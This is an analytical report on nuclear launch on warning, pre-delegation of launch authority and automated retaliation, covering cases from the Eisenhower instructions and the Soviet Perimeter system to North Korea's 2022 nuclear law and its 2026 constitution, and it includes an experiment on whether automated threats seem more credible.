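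The Nautilus Institute reads a partly censored US military instruction as showing that the United States relies first on satellites for early warning and, in regional conflicts, accepts some possible false warnings in return for earlier alerts. Early warning can also prevent a war. According to an article in Himal Magazine, the superpowers wanted time to find out what was happening so that their leaders would not act only on their fears.

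The time leaders get depends mostly on distance. NTI, a nuclear security organisation, estimates that a land-based missile would take about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and the Soviet Union, and a submarine's missile on a low path about 10. China's warning satellites can reportedly alert a command centre in three to four minutes. A radar that India bought from Israel could calculate a missile's course within 110 seconds of launch, according to Scientific American. The table combines these figures and assumes that Pakistan had a radar as good as India's.

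| Attack | Flight time | Time used before the alert | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile between continents | 30 minutes | 3–4 minutes | 26–27 minutes |
| Submarine missile on a low path | 10 minutes | 3–4 minutes | 6–7 minutes |
| Indian Pralay missile to Islamabad | Under 6 minutes | Nearly 2 minutes | About 4 minutes at most |
| Pakistani missile to New Delhi on a low path | 5 minutes | Nearly 2 minutes | About 3 minutes |

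In the time left, a state must check the warning, find its leader, make the decision, send the order and launch the missiles. Even Russia has little time to spare. Postol (2022) estimates that its leaders would get seven to eight minutes of radar warning of an American submarine attack, a quarter to a third of the time that American leaders have.

The physicists Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana calculated in *Early Warning in South Asia* (2003) that satellites and radars would give India and Pakistan roughly the same warning time, at best enough to confirm that the signals were genuine. Leaders would have no time to consult anyone. Any response would have to be fixed in advance and automatic, which would create a significant risk of accidental nuclear war from a false alarm. Better sensors cannot help much because the missile's flight is so short.

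Cruise missiles are even harder to assess, because they fly low and no warning sensor can tell what kind of warhead they carry. *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* estimates that a supersonic missile would take two to five minutes to fly from northern or central India into Pakistan. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile was nuclear. He had reason to stress the danger, but even several times that long would not have been enough for a considered decision.

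North Korea is also too close to its enemy for launch on warning, since South Korea's missiles are just across the border. Many small powers cannot afford launch on warning, because it requires satellites in high orbits, large radars, communications that work during an attack, and missiles kept ready to fire within minutes.

India may still be moving in this direction. Su and colleagues note that it has reportedly discussed buying long-range warning radars from Russia, and that it now stores some missiles in sealed canisters, which let crews keep warheads mounted. The radars would be more useful against China than against Pakistan, because Chinese missiles would mostly have further to fly.

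A state that cannot launch on warning can wait out the attack and hope that some of its arsenal survives. Otherwise it has to make part of the launch decision in advance, by giving commanders authority to fire or by automating retaliation.

### China's silos and early warning

China has the distance and the money for launch on warning. The US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (December 2025) describes China's progress towards what the Pentagon calls an "early warning counterstrike". In 2024 and early 2025 China launched two more satellites that probably carry infrared sensors. Such satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch. Large ground radars, which detect missiles thousands of kilometres away, can probably confirm the alert.

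In December 2024 Chinese crews launched several long-range missiles in quick succession from a training centre, as a real counterstrike would require. China has also probably loaded more than 100 silos in three new fields with solid-fuel missiles. The US Department of Defense expects China to keep refining and practising the counterstrike for the rest of the decade, so even a rich state needs years to make launch on warning work.

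A state that fears it can no longer hide its missiles may prefer to put them in silos, which anyone with satellite pictures can find but which do not depend on hiding. Crews can launch from silos faster than from other platforms, and an attacker has to aim at every silo that might be loaded. If each American warhead has a 90% chance of destroying a silo, aiming two at each of 100 Chinese silos would use 200 warheads and leave about one silo intact. The silos therefore need early warning to be much use for retaliation. With enough warning, China could fire all 100 missiles before the American warheads arrived.

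China still pursues dispersal. *China is building launch pads near its nuclear missile silos* (Torode, Chen and Kawoosa, 2026) describes an expanding network of military sites around the silo fields. Extra pads could give mobile launchers more places to fire from.

China's warhead count has grown more unevenly. In 2020 the Pentagon put the stockpile in the low 200s. In its latest report, the Pentagon puts it in the low 600s through 2024 and describes slower production, but still expects more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China added about 20 warheads in 2025. China would have to add roughly 75 to 95 a year to grow from 620 to 1,000 by 2030.

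Supplies of plutonium and enriched uranium also limit how fast an arsenal can grow. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) judge that China's stocks might be enough for about 1,000 warheads, but that going far beyond that would require new production. Two reactors that could supply the plutonium are behind schedule. But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that satellite images show significant upgrades across the warhead supply chain.

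The American figures call for caution. Kristensen and colleagues can reproduce the Pentagon's total only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. They also note that in 1984 American intelligence expected China to have more than 800 warheads by 1994, a number China still had not reached in 2026. Gorgoń (2026), in *Launch on warning*, argues that China's sensors and chain of command are better evidence of its change in doctrine than its warhead count.

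None of this proves that AI caused China's build-up. Su and colleagues say that nobody has yet directly linked AI to China's early-warning programme. *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma* (Fravel, Hiim and Trøan, 2023) uses Chinese-language sources and finds a security dilemma between China and the United States, in which each side's efforts to protect itself, with both conventional and nuclear forces, make the other feel less safe. The Pentagon thinks China increasingly wants its nuclear weapons to keep the United States out of a conventional war, for example over Taiwan. *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (Zhao, 2024) points to political causes. A government with any of these motives might want more warheads even if it thought its existing force was safe.

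### Why China did not take the quick options first

China's long-standing policy was to keep its warheads separate from its missiles, even during the decades when, according to Wu, its ability to retaliate was far from assured. Mounting them would have cost little, so China's choice fits poorly with the idea that a state that fears for its arsenal takes quick and cheap measures first. China still stores most of its warheads separately, although it may have begun to deploy a few.

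One reason may be that an uncertain deterrent was enough for Beijing. Another is political control. Moving warheads to missile bases costs little money, but a leader has to trust the officers who receive them. Xi Jinping has removed commanders of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, and Kristensen and colleagues think he is therefore unlikely to hand warheads to the military in normal times. Building silos does not require the same trust until the missiles carry warheads.

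Launch on warning takes longer to set up than mounting warheads on missiles, but it eventually requires that step too, because nobody could fetch and mount warheads during a half-hour missile flight. China would have to arm the silos before an attack, perhaps in a crisis.

Pakistan's work on missiles with several warheads was also slow and expensive. States choose slow options when they can afford them and think they have time. A poorer state that expects an attack within months has fewer choices, and its leader may decide that trusting a few commanders is safer than relying on unfinished tunnels.

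### Would a less secure state use AI more dangerously?

A state might hope to save time without trusting more officers by giving part of the job to software. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026), a political scientist and former Pentagon official, argues that the more confident a state is in its second strike, the less likely it is to use AI dangerously in its nuclear forces. He reasons that AI offers speed and endurance but may be unreliable, so a state that is sure it can retaliate after an attack has little reason to accept that risk to save a few minutes. He suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, would find automation more tempting.

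He also expects the pace of AI-driven conventional war to make launch on warning and pre-delegation more attractive, because leaders may fear losing before they can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons.

Using AI for early warning carries risks. Software has no records of real nuclear attacks to learn from, so engineers would have to train it on simulated ones. Its users may then trust it too much, which psychologists call automation bias. Khan (2026) warns that in South Asia, where commanders may have only seconds to check a threat, a false signal or a swarm of drones could produce a misleading picture. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI tend to be overconfident in it. A state new to AI could therefore have a strong motive to use it and poor judgement about when to trust it.

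Horowitz takes the opposite case seriously. Software that recognised a launch sooner could give leaders more time to discover a false alarm. Armed forces want weapons that work, and leaders dislike giving up control over whether to escalate. Autocrats may be torn, because they want to make the decisions themselves but distrust the soldiers who carry them out. An automatic system might look safer to them than pre-delegation, since no general could use it in a coup.

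Horowitz acknowledges that there is not yet enough evidence to test any of this, and the existing evidence is mixed. Russia has one of the two largest arsenals, yet it has pursued an uncrewed nuclear torpedo, which Horowitz links to its weakness in conventional forces. Confidence in a second strike is evidently not the only factor. China has a much smaller arsenal than the United States, but Xi joined President Biden in 2024 in stressing human control over nuclear decisions. Pakistan endorsed an international document with a similar point that year. Such statements are easy to make, and neither China nor Pakistan has shown outsiders how its command system works.

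Kristensen and Korda assume that nuclear states now use AI mainly for maintenance, training and routine monitoring. A state that also wanted to use AI for warning or launch decisions could make many of the changes in software, where satellites would not detect them.

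## How does pre-delegation of launch authority work?

If a leader dies in the first minutes of a war, an officer who already has permission to fire can still retaliate. The order granting this permission must settle several matters that people often confuse.

Pre-delegation gives a commander, such as a colonel at a missile base, the authority to order a launch after specified events, such as a nuclear explosion on home soil and the loss of contact with the capital. To carry out the launch, the colonel also needs armed missiles, an obedient crew and the codes for any locks. Under devolution, the leader's authority passes instead to a successor, perhaps the defence minister, who can fire, wait or negotiate as the leader could have done.

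An officer may be able to launch nuclear weapons without having the authority to do so. Blair (1993) wrote in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that the American and Russian armed forces both held all the codes they needed for an all-out strike, although most people believed they had to get codes from their presidents first.

Devolution can also go wrong. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) describes a March 1964 meeting between President Lyndon Johnson and his military chiefs. According to an aide's notes, power would pass to Defense Secretary Robert McNamara if commanders could not reach Johnson. But the country had no vice president at the time, so the Speaker of the House was next in line by law, and after an attack he and McNamara might each have believed that he was in charge.

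### What locks do, and what delegation does to them

Coded locks on American warheads prevent people who have custody of a weapon from using it without the code. According to a history of the locks from Columbia University, the original worry was more about allies than American officers. At a German airfield, inspectors found a foreign pilot in the cockpit of an aircraft loaded with working nuclear weapons. The only American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to leave without permission, and an inspector told him to shoot the bomb instead.

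The first locks took a three-digit combination. Later ones take up to twelve digits, and some disable the weapon after too many wrong guesses. Since a thief might try to wire around a lock, designers also made weapons that break when tampered with and then have to go back to the factory.

American officers resisted the locks until they saw that, in a crisis, they could scatter locked weapons to make them harder to destroy and still control their use. Even then, progress was slow. In 1974 the defense secretary learned that many short-range weapons had no locks. The Pentagon also set the secret code at missile silos in the United States to eight zeros.

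A leader who delegates authority over locked weapons has to decide how to get the codes to the delegates. If they receive the codes in advance, the lock still stops a thief or a junior crew member, but it no longer stops the delegates from arming the weapon. If the leader keeps the codes until a crisis, an attack may come before the delegates receive them. Some American locks allow a compromise in which two people each know half the code, so neither can arm the weapon alone.

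Another solution is to move the control from the warhead to the aircraft or submarine. Ground crews unlocked the warheads on American B-1 bombers before take-off, but a separate switch stopped the aircrew from releasing them until an authorisation code arrived. Navy warheads had no such locks at sea, partly because messages to submarines are unreliable. A launch instead required several keys and required most of the crew to take part, although the navy later added another control system.

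These safeguards are strongest before the first authorised use. An article in War on the Rocks argues that once a president has ordered a limited strike, the danger of an unauthorised launch grows, just when controlling escalation matters most. Pre-delegation creates a similar weakness earlier, during the crisis, or even in peacetime if those given the authority keep the codes permanently.

### Eisenhower's instructions

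The best documented case is the United States, where President Dwight Eisenhower began in the mid-1950s by letting commanders use nuclear weapons to defend American airspace. Papers released by the National Security Archive, a research group that obtains secret government records, show that presidents accepted almost automatic use against incoming bombers but tried to prevent impulsive use elsewhere.

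In May 1957 Eisenhower approved broader instructions, which officials took more than two years to draft. Burr (2001) lists the holders as top commanders, including those of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic and of Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers. In the version for Strategic Air Command, published as the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, one provision applied only if a nuclear attack on the United States had occurred, as authenticated by procedures the president had approved, and the commander could not reach the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Censors removed the words on what he could do in that case.

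Other provisions restricted how commanders could use the authority. *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (1957), a February draft in the online archive The President and the Bomb, limited commanders to military targets and to the number and size of weapons they needed. They had to report any use to the president immediately. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required the Atlantic commander to warn bomber crews that headquarters might recall them before they reached their targets. The authority lapsed as soon as a commander could reach the president or a successor.

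Burr describes Eisenhower tightening the drafts so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". Eisenhower also thought that delegating to a local commander would be going too far. Yet the conditions remained broad enough that a major conventional assault on American forces abroad could justify a nuclear reply, which was consistent with NATO's plans to use nuclear weapons early in a European war.

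The condition that commanders lose contact with Washington was also weaker than it sounds. Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, reportedly lost contact for part of every day because of ordinary communication faults. He had also reportedly passed his authority down to the next level of command under similar conditions, so Eisenhower's careful drafting could do little to constrain officers he had not chosen.

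The instructions also specified how commanders would respond. Until 1968, if the president died or disappeared during an attack, commanders were to launch a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and regardless of which country was responsible. In October 1968 Johnson's advisers unanimously recommended letting commanders make a limited response against the country responsible, and answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, told Johnson that the old plan "was dangerous," and Johnson approved the changes the next day.

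It is not clear whether any of this survives. In 1998, the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* quoted unnamed sources as saying that some elements did. Burr found in 2012 that the public record still did not settle the question.

### Soviet commanders in Cuba

In Cuba in 1962, some Soviet officers could launch nuclear weapons, but historians still dispute whether they had the authority to do so. The National Security Archive (2013) counts 98 short-range nuclear weapons on the island: 80 warheads for cruise missiles, 12 for Luna rockets and six bombs. These could be used without codes from Moscow. As far as its researchers know, the larger missiles, which could reach American cities, did need codes.

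A draft order of 8 September would have let local commanders use the short-range weapons if the United States attacked and they could not contact Moscow. The defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, never signed it. Thirty years later General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped plan the operation, said that Malinovsky had given the commanders the same permission orally. But according to *Warsaw Pact*, the Soviet commander in Cuba, General Issa Pliev, never had authority to order nuclear use.

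On 27 October 1962, at the height of the crisis, Malinovsky prohibited Pliev from using nuclear weapons without orders from Moscow (Malinovsky 1962, *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV*). The National Security Archive takes this as indirect evidence that the officers had expected to use them. But in the English translation Malinovsky writes that he is *confirming* the prohibition, which suggests that it already existed, so the telegram fits either account.

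In an invasion, the answer might not have mattered. The National Security Archive thinks the troops would in all likelihood have fired short-range nuclear weapons in their first salvo. The weapons had no coded locks, so only obedience to a telegram would have stopped them. This is a warning to small nuclear powers about giving launch permission orally, because officers under attack may remember it as broader than the leader intended, and the leader may have no time to correct them.

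### Britain's letters of last resort

Each of Britain's four missile submarines carries an identical handwritten letter from the prime minister, in a safe inside another safe. Forces News reports that the letter can give one of four instructions: retaliate, do not retaliate, use your own judgement, or place the submarine under American or Australian command if possible.

The captain decides whether to retaliate only if the letter's instruction is "use your own judgement." If the prime minister ordered retaliation in the letter, the captain carries out that decision after the prime minister's death. Either way, the crew must already have everything it needs to fire, since nobody in London would be left to send a code.

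If the prime minister is killed or incapacitated, launch authority passes first to a "second person", usually a senior minister, whom the prime minister has named. The letters apply only if an attack has killed or incapacitated both of them and destroyed the government, according to *Letters of last resort* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

The list of options comes from press reports. *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held* (Pashby, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Ministry of Defence replied to a request by saying it held no documents on the options. The ministry had said earlier that it does not keep old letters after a new prime minister replaces them. A rival therefore knows that the system exists but cannot know the instructions in the current letter. They may even forbid retaliation, but an attacker that relied on this would risk losing its cities.

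### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union developed Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand", in the 1970s so that its missiles could retaliate after an attack had killed its leaders. Blair describes how it worked, drawing on interviews with Russians who designed and operated it.

1. In a crisis the general staff sends a message to a protected radio station. The message contains part of the codes that unlock the missiles.
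2. Equipment at the station checks whether it has lost contact with the general staff and whether nuclear weapons have exploded nearby.
3. If both have happened, the station forms a launch order with the complete codes and transmits it by buried antenna to command rockets as far as 600 miles away.
4. The command rockets fly for about 30 minutes over the missile fields and broadcast the order, and the missiles below launch.

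In November 1984 the Soviets fired two long-range missiles 40 minutes apart, in a test that American intelligence watched but did not understand. The first missile was a command rocket, which relayed the launch order to the second.

Accounts differ on how much Perimeter relied on people. Blair says that a small team carried out certain mechanical procedures and the rest was automatic. West Hawaii Today (2012), in an article about Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system, describes a handful of duty officers in a deep bunker who might have had to decide whether to retaliate. The journalist David Hoffman, quoted by Daily Kos (2009), says that Soviet planners drew up a fully automatic version but rejected it as too risky. The later accounts make a human decision more likely. If so, Perimeter mainly delegated launch authority to unknown officers under strict conditions.

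Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019), a research site, gives more detail from the notes of Gennady Khromov, who had worked for the Soviet Military Industrial Commission. After a warning, leaders could issue a "preliminary command". This made a launch physically possible, presumably by removing some locks, and authorised the military to retaliate if certain conditions were met. One condition was probably loss of contact with the leadership. Another was confirmed nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, without which nobody could order a launch.

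That condition reduced the danger of false alarms. Leaders could respond to a warning by issuing the preliminary command, which they would not regret as they would a launch if the warning proved false. Two veterans of the programme, quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, said that its purpose was to restrain hotheads in Moscow, who would have less reason to fire early if retaliation was certain.

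A small nuclear power would struggle to copy this. The Soviet Union could wait for nuclear explosions because it had thousands of warheads spread across a huge country. A state with 60 warheads may lose most of them in the first salvo. It may also fear a conventional attack on its leaders, as North Korea fears South Korea's accurate missiles, and such an attack would cause no nuclear explosion. Its leader would then want a looser condition, such as an attack on the command, which North Korea wrote into law in 2022. A looser condition leaves more to an officer's judgment and is easier to meet by mistake.

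### How many people should hold the authority?

Suppose a leader authorizes k people to order retaliation, each able to act alone, and an attack cuts off each person with probability 0.5. The chance that nobody can retaliate is 0.5^k. Suppose also that during a crisis each person has a probability q of wrongly ordering a launch, through error or disobedience. The chance of at least one wrongful launch is 1 − (1 − q)^k. The table uses q = 1%. All these numbers are invented because nobody has the data to estimate them.

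| Holders (k) | Nobody can retaliate | At least one wrongful launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% |
| 2 | 25% | 2% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 3% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.6% |

Each extra holder adds half as much benefit as the one before, but the added danger stays at nearly one percentage point. The benefit also matters only if an attack comes, while the danger is present in every crisis. If the chance of attack is 10%, a second holder reduces the chance of being attacked and unable to reply by 2.5 points, and a third by 1.25 points. A fourth reduces it by only about 0.6 points, which is less than the danger it adds. If the chance of attack is 2%, even the second holder adds more danger than protection.

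This comparison treats a wrongful launch and a failure to retaliate as equally bad. Many people would think a wrongful launch is worse, because it starts a nuclear war, while retaliation comes too late to save anyone from the first attack. But the comparison also leaves out that delegation may deter an attack that would otherwise have happened. A leader who expects to be killed in the attack may also care little about the difference between the two failures.

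Repeated crises raise the danger. With five holders and q at 1%, the chance of at least one wrongful launch over ten crises is about 39%. This is a strong argument for authority that begins only when the leader activates it, as with Perimeter, and ends when the crisis does. But an attacker may strike before the leader has activated it.

Requiring agreement between holders reduces the risk of wrongful use but makes retaliation less certain. If any two of five holders must agree, the chance of a wrongful launch falls from 4.9% to about 0.1%. The chance that too few remain in contact to retaliate rises from 3.1% to about 19%.

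These figures assume that holders fail independently, but often they will not. One strike can kill five generals in the same bunker, and generals who use the same radio network can all lose contact at once. If there is a 10% chance that one attack cuts everybody off, the chance that nobody can retaliate is about 13% with five holders and still about 10% with ten. Pre-delegation therefore requires spending on separate locations and communications for the holders, as well as a signed order.

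Mistakes can also share a cause. If one false report reaches all five holders, two of them may agree because both have seen it, so the chance of a wrongful launch under the rule that requires agreement is much higher than 0.1%. Fear in a crisis can also raise q for everyone. If q rises to 5% for each of the five holders, the chance that at least one launches wrongly is about 23%. The fifth holder is probably also more junior than the first, with less information and fewer people to consult.

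### Making a rival believe it

Delegation can help a state retaliate even if nobody else knows about it, but it deters a decapitation attack only if the attacker knows about it beforehand and believes it. For this reason, Yarynich called keeping the Soviet Perimeter system secret utter stupidity. Even in secret, Perimeter could serve its other purpose of reducing the pressure on Soviet leaders to fire early, because they knew about it.

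Other governments have also kept pre-delegation secret. Eisenhower wanted only six or seven commanders to read his instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody. Their existence became public only in the early 1980s. According to Burr, one reason for the secrecy was that Secretary of State John Foster Dulles feared allies would restrict American weapons or even expel American forces if they learned of the instructions. American intelligence never detected the short-range warheads in Cuba, so any authority that Pliev had to use them could not have deterred an invasion.

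Publishing everything would create a different danger. If an attacker learned the identities of three of the five holders in the example and could be sure of cutting them off, the chance of no retaliation would rise from 3% to 25%. AI that sorts intercepted communications might help identify them, since officers with launch authority probably have unusual equipment and contacts. An attacker who knew the conditions for launch could try to avoid meeting them, for example by using only conventional weapons against a system that requires a nuclear explosion, or by sending false messages to convince the holders that their leader was still alive.

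A state can try to reveal enough to deter a rival but too little to help it attack, as Britain does. It can announce that officers have authority to retaliate if the leader dies, and keep their names, number and codes secret. But a leader who has delegated nothing can make the same announcement at no risk of a wrongful launch, and the rival knows this. If the rival thinks there is an even chance that the five holders exist, and that otherwise only the leader can order retaliation, it would put the chance of no retaliation at about 27%. That is much better for the defender than the 50% the rival would estimate if it were sure that only the leader could order retaliation, but much worse than the 3% it would estimate if it were sure that the five holders existed.

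An autocrat who regularly purges his generals will find it hard to convince anyone that he has given them nuclear authority, but he may find it easier to claim that he has given it to a machine. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, think claims of automation may be more credible from autocrats known to distrust their armed forces. They also note that such claims are very hard to verify, because no state would show a rival its source code, and that states have a reason to bluff. In 2025, Shanahan found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its formal launch decisions, but he warned that the perception of reduced human control could itself be destabilising.

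### An experiment on automated threats

In *Out of the Loop*, Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz (2025) tested whether people find a nuclear threat more believable when a machine would carry it out. They compare a nuclear crisis to a game of chicken, in which a driver can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel. A leader who threatens nuclear war may back down when the moment comes, but a computer takes the consequences into account only if someone has programmed it to.

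The scenario is set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and President Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. Every participant first read a version with a vague warning, then one with an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries. In one form of the explicit threat, Putin would decide whether to launch, and in the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO attack. Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon and said whether they would support defying the threat.

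The researchers ran the experiment three times.

| Participants | Date | Did automation make the threat more believable? | Did it make people less willing to defy the threat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the British public | September 2023 | Yes, by about 12 points | Yes; 20% strongly opposed defiance, against 11% |
| About 1,060 members of the British public | February 2024 | Yes | In the expected direction, but not statistically significant |
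| 117 British members of parliament | October 2024 | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) | Yes, by about 9 points |

In the first survey, each participant read only one of the two explicit threats. The automated version stated that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The researchers removed that sentence from the later surveys to make the test harder. The sample of parliamentarians was small, so each read both explicit threats, in random order.

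Making the threat explicit mattered more to the public than automating it. In the first survey, 35% thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon after a vague warning, and 56% thought so after an explicit threat. Automation raised the perceived chance of accidental nuclear use by more than 13 points in that survey, but parliamentarians saw no significant difference in that risk.

The parliamentarians' answers are the most relevant to policy but the hardest to interpret, because they became less willing to defy the automated threat even though they did not think Russia was more likely to carry it out. The change was only 0.18 points on the full seven-point scale. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the parliamentarians may have felt less sure of their estimates when they could not bargain with a machine, or may have thought an AI threat gave them a better excuse for backing down.

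The experiment is weak evidence about delegation as a defence against decapitation. In its scenario, Russia was the aggressor and its leader was alive and issuing threats. Participants were deciding whether to help an ally, and nobody was planning a first strike. They had to judge whether Putin would be willing to start a nuclear war. An attacker planning to kill a leader has less reason to doubt that the survivors would want to retaliate. It would mainly be unsure whether they could, and automation might affect beliefs about ability quite differently from beliefs about willingness.

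The scenario also left no doubt that the automated system was on, because British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed it. A real government would seldom have such confirmation. The comparison was between a machine and Putin, so it gives no direct evidence about delegating launch authority to officers. To test defensive delegation, researchers could ask military planners whether they would still recommend a decapitation strike after the target announced, without proof, that several unnamed officers could retaliate.

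## What has North Korea changed in its nuclear command?

North Korea has come close to making such an announcement. A law of September 2022 requires an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's nuclear command, and a constitution revised in March 2026 lets the leader, Kim Jong Un, delegate the use of nuclear weapons. The constitution itself almost certainly does not require a nuclear strike if a foreign enemy kills Kim, although several news outlets, conflating it with the 2022 law, reported in May 2026 that it did.

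### The 2022 law

An earlier law, passed in 2013, gave Kim the exclusive right to make the final decision on nuclear use. Outsiders knew little else about the command system, according to the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK's NC3 System*. The law also described a fairly restrained policy. CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* says that, under the law, North Korea would use nuclear weapons to deter or answer an attack by a nuclear state, and would spare non-nuclear states that did not join the attack.

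The law of September 2022 kept Kim's "monolithic command" and gave him "all decisive powers concerning nuclear weapons" (English wording from AKIpress, *North Korea declares being a nuclear state*, 2022). But under Article 3, if hostile forces attack the nuclear command system and endanger it, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following an "operation plan decided in advance" (quoted in Davenport, *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, 2022). No earlier North Korean law had included such an order.

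The clause's condition is danger to the command system, not Kim's death. It would not apply if Kim died of a heart attack, but it might if bombs cut his communications and left him unharmed. The clause does not name anyone to judge whether the danger is serious enough.

Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment doubted that North Korea had a machine that would launch nuclear weapons "automatically". He expected the system to rely on people, according to The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*, a Reuters report from the week of the law. For example, the first secretary of the ruling party might confirm that an enemy had killed Kim, and that confirmation would authorise the launch. If Panda is right, Article 3 describes pre-delegation to a senior official.

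Another part of the law lists five situations in which North Korea may use nuclear weapons, including first. CSIS gives them as follows:

- an attack with nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction
- a nuclear or conventional strike on the leadership or the nuclear command
- a lethal attack on important strategic targets
- a military need to stop a war from spreading and to seize the initiative
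- a catastrophic threat to the state or its people.

The first three conditions apply even if the attack is only imminent, so Kim could fire first if he thought a decapitation attack was coming. The list permits him to act while he is in command, whereas Article 3 sets out what others must do once an attack has endangered that command.

### Article 89 of the constitution

In September 2023 North Korea's parliament, the Supreme People's Assembly, wrote the policy of building up nuclear forces into the constitution. Kim said this made the policy permanent, according to DW's *North Korea enshrines nuclear weapons in constitution* (2023). The constitutional article on Kim's military powers still referred to "all armed forces" without singling out nuclear ones.

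The assembly revised the constitution again on 23 March 2026. Michigan Public's *Kim vows to 'irreversibly' cement North Korea's nuclear status* (2026) reported that state media announced the revision without saying what had changed. The changes became known in May, when South Korea's unification ministry released a copy it had obtained.

Under Article 89, as translated into English in North Korea Leadership Watch's *DPRK Constitution 2026*, Kim commands all the armed forces as chairman of the State Affairs Commission. The article separately gives him command over the nuclear forces, and he "may delegate authority over the use of nuclear weapons" to a state nuclear command body. Kim appoints that body's members, and the 2022 law requires them to assist him from the decision to use nuclear weapons to its execution, according to Bulin in *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for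 an automatic nuclear strike*.

Article 89 allows Kim to delegate his authority but does not require him to. It sets no conditions and does not mention an attack, retaliation or his death, so he could delegate permanently, only in a crisis, or never. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) uses "should" in its main text, which would suggest a duty to delegate, but its own side-by-side translation uses "may", as does North Korea Leadership Watch's translation.

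| Text | Who commands nuclear use | If an attack endangers the command |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 law | Kim alone | No automatic strike |
| September 2022 law | Kim alone | Automatic strike under a plan made in advance |
| 2023 constitution | Kim, as commander of all armed forces | No provision in the article on command |
| March 2026 constitution | Kim, who may delegate to the nuclear command body | No provision in the article on command |

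### How the May 2026 reports went wrong

According to Sinkewicz (2026), in *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike*, the claim about a constitutional duty to retaliate spread from The Telegraph, a British newspaper. The claim followed a briefing by South Korea's National Intelligence Service. A typical version, The News International's *North Korea ‘will fire nuclear weapon’ if Kim is killed* (2026), begins by reporting that a changed constitution requires the military to retaliate if a foreign adversary assassinates Kim.

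It then quotes "the revised Article 3 of the nuclear policy law" as evidence. That article belongs to the ordinary law of 2022. Apart from small differences in translation, the quoted words match those North Korean state media published in September 2022, so the order was more than three and a half years old.

Officials and experts contributed to the confusion. bne IntelliNews' *North Korea changes constitution to trigger nuclear strike* quotes South Korean officials saying the provision calls for an immediate launch if anyone threatens the leadership. Kwon (2026), in *North Korea adds territorial clause, expands nuclear powers*, reported that Park Won-gon, a professor at Ewha Womans University in Seoul, said the new framework could let a nuclear response go ahead automatically even if Kim could not decide. Article 89 does not itself contain the 2022 law's order, but it provides a body that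 could carry it out, so Park's reading is reasonable if one takes the law and the constitution together.

On 10 or 11 November 2026 (reports differ), North Korea posted the constitution on Naenara, a state website that had carried no full text since March 2024. *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers* (Reddy, 2026) describes this as the first publication of the full text since the March revision. Until then, accounts of the wording had relied on a copy from Seoul. The posted text gives Kim command over the nuclear forces and the power to delegate their use, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea unveils revised constitution reflecting 'two hostile states' policy*.

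The Korea Times' *North Korea posts revised constitution online on propaganda website* (2026) found the text largely identical to the May version. The differences the two newspapers list concern the cabinet and the special courts. North Korea Leadership Watch's translation of the earlier version has no automatic-strike clause. The translation omits Articles 102 and 103, but such a clause is unlikely to be there, because those articles fall between the assembly's voting rules and the section on the State Affairs Commission.

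The November publication therefore made clear what Kim is allowed to do, but not whether he has delegated any authority, to whom, or with which codes.

### The attacks that Pyongyang fears

South Korea's plans give Kim reason to worry about his command. South Korea began developing the Kill Chain, its plan for pre-emptive strikes, about a decade before the 2022 law. Nam describes attacks on the North's command only as retaliation for nuclear use, but in The Business Standard's account, the first strikes would hit missiles and possibly senior leaders. Yoon Suk-yeol, who became president in May 2022, gave the Kill Chain new public emphasis and spent heavily on stealth fighters and submarine-launched missiles to carry it out.

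The United States has had similar plans. During the tensions of 2017, the Trump administration denied that it intended a limited "bloody nose" strike on North Korea, but the journalist Bob Woodward later wrote that it had privately updated its war plans for killing the leadership. Davenport notes that American and South Korean forces have also simulated such an attack in joint exercises. In his speech on the 2022 law, Kim named the Kill Chain as a justification for North Korea's nuclear programme.

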